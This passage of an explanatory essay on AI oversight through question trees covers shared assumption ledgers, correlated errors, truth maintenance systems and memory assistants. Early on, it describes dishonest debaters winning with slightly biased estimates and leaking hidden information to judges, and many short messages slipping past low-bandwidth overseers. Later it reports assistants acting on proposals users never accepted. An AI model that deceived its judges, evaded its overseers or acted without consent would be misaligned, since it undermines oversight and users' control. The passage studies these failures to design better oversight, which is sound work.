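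Cross-examination also reveals what someone meant, but not what everyone should do. If it exposed two different discount rates, the town would still have to choose one and record it somewhere, such as in a ledger.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but did not report how much it improved judges' accuracy. Research on debate in general suggests judges can get missing context from the debaters. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat advice from a single AI when the judge can't see the text in question. Studies of mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains.

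Knowing exactly what every statement in an argument means may not be enough to find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest arguments so long that even the honest debater, who knows the conclusion is wrong, can't find the faulty step. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification, so better definitions would not remove it from question trees either.

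Small, accurate messages can also carry more information than they seem to. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can bias its estimates slightly, stay within the permitted error and still win. Each bias can reveal a little about a hidden matter that the judge was never asked to consider, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Low-bandwidth overseers may face a similar risk if they read many short messages in a row. A hundred 20-bit messages can carry 2,000 bits, so a limit meant to keep out attacks has to cover everything an overseer reads while working on a question.

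## What happens when an entry is wrong or has to change?

A wrong ledger entry reaches every branch in its scope, whereas a wrong answer in one branch affects only the nodes above it. Another branch may expose the wrong answer, but branches that use the same wrong entry agree with each other because they share the mistake. Whoever corrects the entry has to find every answer that used it and everything other nodes built on those answers.

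### When agreement stops being evidence

Suppose nine checkers independently answer a yes/no question and each errs 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose that all nine rely on one ledger entry, which is wrong 5% of the time and then misleads all of them. The majority is wrong whenever the entry is, and otherwise it is wrong at the old rate:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0196 ≈ 0.069.

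| Checkers | Wrong majority without a shared entry | Wrong majority with a shared entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 5.0% |

(Illustration.)

More checkers can't bring the rate of wrong majorities below 5%. Checking the entry itself would help more. If its error rate fell from 5% to 1%, nine checkers would reach a wrong majority 2.9% of the time.

A shared entry makes unanimous agreement especially misleading. Without the entry, a unanimous verdict from the nine checkers would be wrong about four times in a million. With it, 28% would be wrong, nearly all because of a bad entry. A 7–2 majority would be wrong only 0.1% of the time, since a bad entry would have misled the two dissenters as well. Real entries rarely mislead everyone in the same way, but a parent should still be wary of counting votes from branches that share an assumption. In the million-step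 Towers of Hanoi run, voting caught slips in single moves, but a mistake in the strategy included in every prompt could have won every vote.

### Finding the answers that rest on an entry

Suppose the town in the bus example applies for a federal grant, and the top node changes the discount rate in C1 from 3% to 7% to meet the grant's rules. If each answer lists the entries and earlier answers it used, software can find the stale ones:

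| Answer | Rests on | With C1 at 3% | With C1 at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefits | C2 | $1.0m | Still valid |
| Yearly costs | C2 | $0.9m | Still valid |
| Benefits over 12 years | Yearly benefits, C1 | $9.95m | $7.94m |
| Costs over 12 years | Yearly costs, C1 | $8.96m | $7.15m |
| Net result | Benefits and costs over 12 years | Gain of $1.00m | Gain of $0.79m |
| Gross bill for each way of charging | C2, D1 | $52m or $57m | Still valid |
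| Recommendation | Net result, gross bill, G1 | Buy electric buses | Buy electric buses |

(Illustration.)

Four of the seven answers become stale, but only two of them cite C1. The other two, the net result and the recommendation, depend on C1 through other answers, so the search for stale answers has to continue up the tree. A stale answer isn't necessarily wrong, and here the recommendation stays the same.

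The nodes have to redo their work from the bottom up. If the parent subtracts after only the benefits branch has switched to 7%, it gets the original mixed-rate loss of $1.02m again, this time because the branches used different versions of the same entry. Each answer should therefore be labeled with the version it used, and the parent should wait until the two versions match.

Some changes are too small to justify the work. Raising the rate from 3% to 3.1% would reduce the gain by about $6,000, so the entry's owner could reasonably keep the old figures and add a note.

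### Reliance that nobody records

The search finds only the dependencies that workers report. Suppose a worker has to choose between two batteries, and the better one costs $90,000 more but saves $10,000 a year for 12 years. At 3%, the savings are worth about $99,500, so the worker recommends the better battery. At 7%, they are worth only about $79,400. If the worker returned "buy the better battery" without citing C1, the recommendation will look valid after the rate changes. (Illustration.)

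Pointers reduce this risk because software can log every entry a node opens, whether or not the worker mentions it. The log may include entries that made no difference, which leads to some unnecessary work. The log is useless under full broadcast because every node has opened every entry.

A parent could also rerun a random sample of the answers that supposedly don't depend on the changed entry. For example, suppose 10% of them actually do, and each of those changes when a worker redoes it. A sample of 20 would then have an 88% chance of including at least one. Finding one would show the parent that the records are incomplete, but not which other answers to distrust.

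### Truth maintenance

The idea of keeping such records dates from the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that attaches a justification to each belief. When a belief changes, the program re-examines every belief that depends on it. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions responsible instead of undoing its most recent step, which may not be the cause. It also records a summary of the failure so that it can avoid the same combination of assumptions later.

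A belief can also rest on the absence of another belief. The bus ledger could use this for a default such as "state sums in 2026 prices unless a branch reports newer quotes". The default would then lapse automatically when the first newer quote arrives. Doyle later pointed out that the method isn't limited to beliefs, which matters here because many ledger entries are decisions.

Doyle's kind of system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time. The version in de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* stores each conclusion with its assumptions, so it can hold several incompatible sets at once and switch between them without retracting anything. If the town failed to get its grant and returned to 3%, the old figures would be usable again immediately.

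The system stores contradictory sets of assumptions as "nogoods". For example, if the council lowered its spending cap to $55m, that cap and route charging would together form a nogood, because route charging costs $57m. Depot charging, at $52m, would still fit, and no branch would have to estimate costs again.

De Kleer illustrates how much work this saves with a small puzzle of three two-way choices. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 lengthy calculations. Undoing choices in reverse order takes 14, eight of which are easy to avoid with good records. But the system's records can miss a dependency if the problem solver bases a decision on what the system currently treats as true and doesn't report it. The unreported use of C1 in the battery choice is a similar failure.

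### Discard one assumption or the whole subtask?

*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) studies this problem in AI agents that split tasks into several levels of subtasks. Each subtask has its own memory, which can contain assumptions that depend on facts at higher levels. In one example, an agent is holding a block and has noted an empty place on the table. Another block lands there, but the note remains, so the agent tries to put its block in the occupied place. In another, a simulated fighter pilot counts the planes, finds its side outnumbered and chooses a defensive attack. When an enemy plane flees, the old count stays in memory even though it is now wrong.

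Programmers had been writing rules by hand to remove outdated assumptions. Wray and Laird found that the designers of the full pilot program, which had more than 450 subtasks, often couldn't list every condition under which an assumption should be removed. The agents then failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce. A parent who has to predict which answers a new discount rate will affect faces the same difficulty.

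The researchers compared two automatic solutions. One, Assumption Justification, records the higher-level facts behind each assumption and withdraws only the assumptions whose facts have changed. The researchers abandoned it after it made the agent take at least twice as long in a flight simulator called Air-Soar, where the records also kept growing during long manoeuvres.

For each subtask, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification keeps one list of the higher-level facts the subtask relies on, and adds to it as the subtask uses more of them. When any fact on the list changes, the agent discards the entire subtask and restarts it if it is still needed. This repeats some work but requires much less record-keeping. The agents' original software, Soar, set the list once, when a subtask began, so it missed facts the subtask used only later.

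Wray and Laird tested this method against the original software in two domains. In one, agents had to build a tower from three blocks, starting from each of 981 arrangements. In the other, a lead pilot and a wing pilot flew a simulated ten-minute patrol, with about 50 runs for each combination of role and software.

| Agent | Rules, original software | Rules, new method | Computing time, original software | Computing time, new method |
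|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block builder | 188 | 175 | 413 ms | 392 ms |
| Lead pilot | 591 | 539 | 1,683 ms | 1,030 ms |
| Wing pilot | 591 | 539 | 12,576 ms | 2,175 ms |

The agents needed fewer hand-written rules because the software now removed outdated assumptions. But restarting made the block builder take 62% more decisions. It still ran slightly faster, because of a feature of Soar that other systems may not share. Restarting also slowed the pilots, who took 0.95 seconds to launch a missile instead of 0.27, although no enemy escaped as a result.

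Most of the wing pilot's improvement came from sharing a record across subtasks rather than from discarding stale work. Under the new method, anything an agent has to remember regardless of later changes must go in the top-level memory. Steering commands moved there too, and because every subtask could see them, two subtasks no longer issued the same command.

Discarding a whole subtask works best when its parts depend on the same facts, as they should if the designer has divided the task well. Tracking individual answers makes more sense in a question tree, because looking up a dependency takes a computer almost no time compared with another 15 minutes of a person's work, and redoing the whole benefits branch would mean recalculating yearly figures that don't depend on the discount rate.

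Restarting can also leave the effects of earlier actions in place. Wray and Laird mention a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove first. Similarly, a branch that has asked a manufacturer to hold a price may need to cancel the request before it drops the plan.

### Workspaces that stay open

In a simple question tree, a worker's answer is final once the parent has used it. Ought proposed keeping every workspace open so that later workers can make small improvements, or pass if they see none to make. When someone changes an answer, the system passes the change to the parent workspace and marks that workspace as stale, so another worker has to look at it. Editing a question also makes the workspace that answers it stale. The tree can start with an empty answer and improve gradually.

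This scheme handles a changed ledger entry well, since an entry sent with a question is in effect part of the question. But if every question in the earlier tree of 1,365 nodes included the whole ledger, editing one entry would mark every workspace as stale. If the system instead tracks which entries each answer used, changing an entry used by only one bottom node affects at most six workspaces, that node's and the five above it.

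Ought left an algorithm to choose which stale workspace to repair first, because each worker sees only one workspace. It thought repeatedly going through all of them might be enough if only the eventual answer matters, but the order could greatly affect the amount of work. When an entry changes, starting at the bottom avoids combining figures in a parent workspace when those figures are about to change. Ought also left open how repeated improvement would relate to correcting errors, since any additional work can introduce new mistakes.

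### Checking whether a conclusion still stands

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies truth maintenance to ordinary conversation. A language model classifies each remark as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting, revising or resolving. A conventional program then updates a record of what each claim depends on and whether the claim still holds. Before accepting a new statement, the program checks everything that statement depends on.

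In one of their examples, a team has to choose a design for a shared document editor. Alice chooses Yjs, a software library for shared editing, on three assumptions: documents will stay short, people will edit in bursts, and a plan for long-running documents remains unconfirmed. The record includes Bob's dissent. If the third assumption changes, the system should flag the choice of Yjs but leave a separate decision about access rights alone.

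He and colleagues tested how much it matters to follow indirect dependencies. In 64 scenarios, they withdrew a premise and asked which later steps lost their support. Searching only for direct dependents gave the complete, correct list in 13 scenarios. Following the links to the end did so in all 64, as expected when the links are correct. In the bus example, searching only for direct dependents would have missed the net result and the recommendation.

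GPT-4o, a fairly old model, also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain of reasoning, and 61 when it read about 51,000 tokens of surrounding material. The program's main advantage in this test was therefore speed. It answered such queries in under a microsecond, even for conversations of 2,000 turns, and always gave the same result.

The map was more useful when a model had to answer questions from a long list in which 35–40% of the facts were replaced by later ones. Five models answered 64–74% of the questions that required linking several facts when they used the map, compared with 4–13% when they used ordinary retrieval, which can return old and new facts together. On long general conversations, the system scored higher than retrieval when a relevant premise had been revised (0.249 against 0.202) and about the same when none had (0.347 against 0.353).

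These results depend on the language model recording the links correctly. When the text stated each change plainly, the model removed the outdated premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. In a more natural conversation among engineers, the best of the four models tested got the full set of operations right only half the time at the four turns where the discussion changed direction. Newer models would probably do better, but a question tree resembles the engineers' conversation more than it resembles a list of numbered edits.

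### How a suggestion becomes a decision

An entry can also become wrong without anyone changing its content. If a worker writes "assuming 3% for now" and the next summary reads "discount rate: 3%", a guess has turned into a decision. The reverse happened in the office experiment with handoff notes, where a binding restriction became weaker as one agent passed it to another.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this happening often in personal assistants with long-term memory. In one scenario, the assistant announces that it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees or changes the subject, asking how to remove grass stains from jeans. Months later, a colleague sends an invitation. The assistant should accept it if the user agreed, and otherwise ask the user first.

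They wrote 160 such scenarios, each with five versions of the history: the user accepted the proposal, ignored it, later revised it, limited it to certain situations, or never received it. They paired the accepted and ignored versions and counted how often an assistant acted in the first and asked in the second. Across four models, each tested with four memory systems or the full history, the best combination handled 23% of these pairs correctly. Two of the same memory systems scored 75% on ordinary tests of remembering users' preferences or updated facts.

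When ignored proposals remained in the memory of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86–100% of them appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. When the user had revised an arrangement, Hermes kept the outdated version in 27–47% of cases. Of the limited arrangements that OpenJarvis stored, only 4–11% included the limits on when they applied.

Even the full history didn't prevent such mistakes. One user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of four models that could read this still set up a video call with the user's editor. With one memory system, adding the text of a proposal without its status raised the share of ignored proposals that the model Qwen carried out from 26% to 53%. A ledger that lists suggestions without clearly marking them as open could have the same effect.

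To fix this, Chen and colleagues added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, its scope, any earlier version and the supporting dialogue. The ledger also marks each arrangement as confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. An assistant's proposal stays pending until the user accepts it. Before taking an action with consequences, the system checks the ledger and then the original dialogue.

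| Memory | Model | Pairs handled correctly, original | With ledger and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | DeepSeek | 6% | 56% |
| Full history | Qwen | 13% | 49% |
| LangMem | DeepSeek | 17% | 36% |
| LangMem | Qwen | 21% | 51% |

Results improved in all ten combinations of model and memory tested, but the assistants still failed on about half the pairs or more. The checks account for part of the improvement. Using the memory system MemOS, DeepSeek handled 27% of pairs correctly with similar checks but no ledger, and 44% with both. For Qwen, the figures were 36% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

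The same rule could apply to a question tree. An entry would stay open until the person or node with authority over it made a decision, and the entry would link to that decision. A worker's guess would then not become a settled convention just because a summary repeated it.

### How a branch can object

Only the owner named in an entry may change it. A worker who thinks the entry is wrong can still follow it and attach an objection to the answer: "$8.96m, using C1 and C2. Objection to C1: the grant rules require 7%, which would give $7.15m." The parent can still combine this answer with the others, and the owner of C1 learns why the worker would change the entry and how that would affect the answer.

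If nine branches use a 3% rate because it is in the ledger, their agreement is not evidence that the rate is right. Objections can be evidence, though. If three branches separately find a grant rule that requires 7%, the owner has good reason to recheck the entry. But if those branches are copies of one model that read the same page, their three objections should count for little more than one.

If an objection to a convention shows only that another rate would also be reasonable, the owner may keep the old rate to avoid redoing the work. If the objection is to the spending cap, even the top node can only pass it on to the council, which owns the cap.

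The system of He and colleagues lets someone with authority settle a matter while keeping the dissent on record. A ledger could also store each rejected objection behind a pointer, along with the owner's reply. Later branches wouldn't need to raise the same point, and the owner could find the old argument for 7% if the town's grant application made the reply obsolete. While deciding, the owner can change the entry's status back to open so that branches that haven't started report their figures at both rates.
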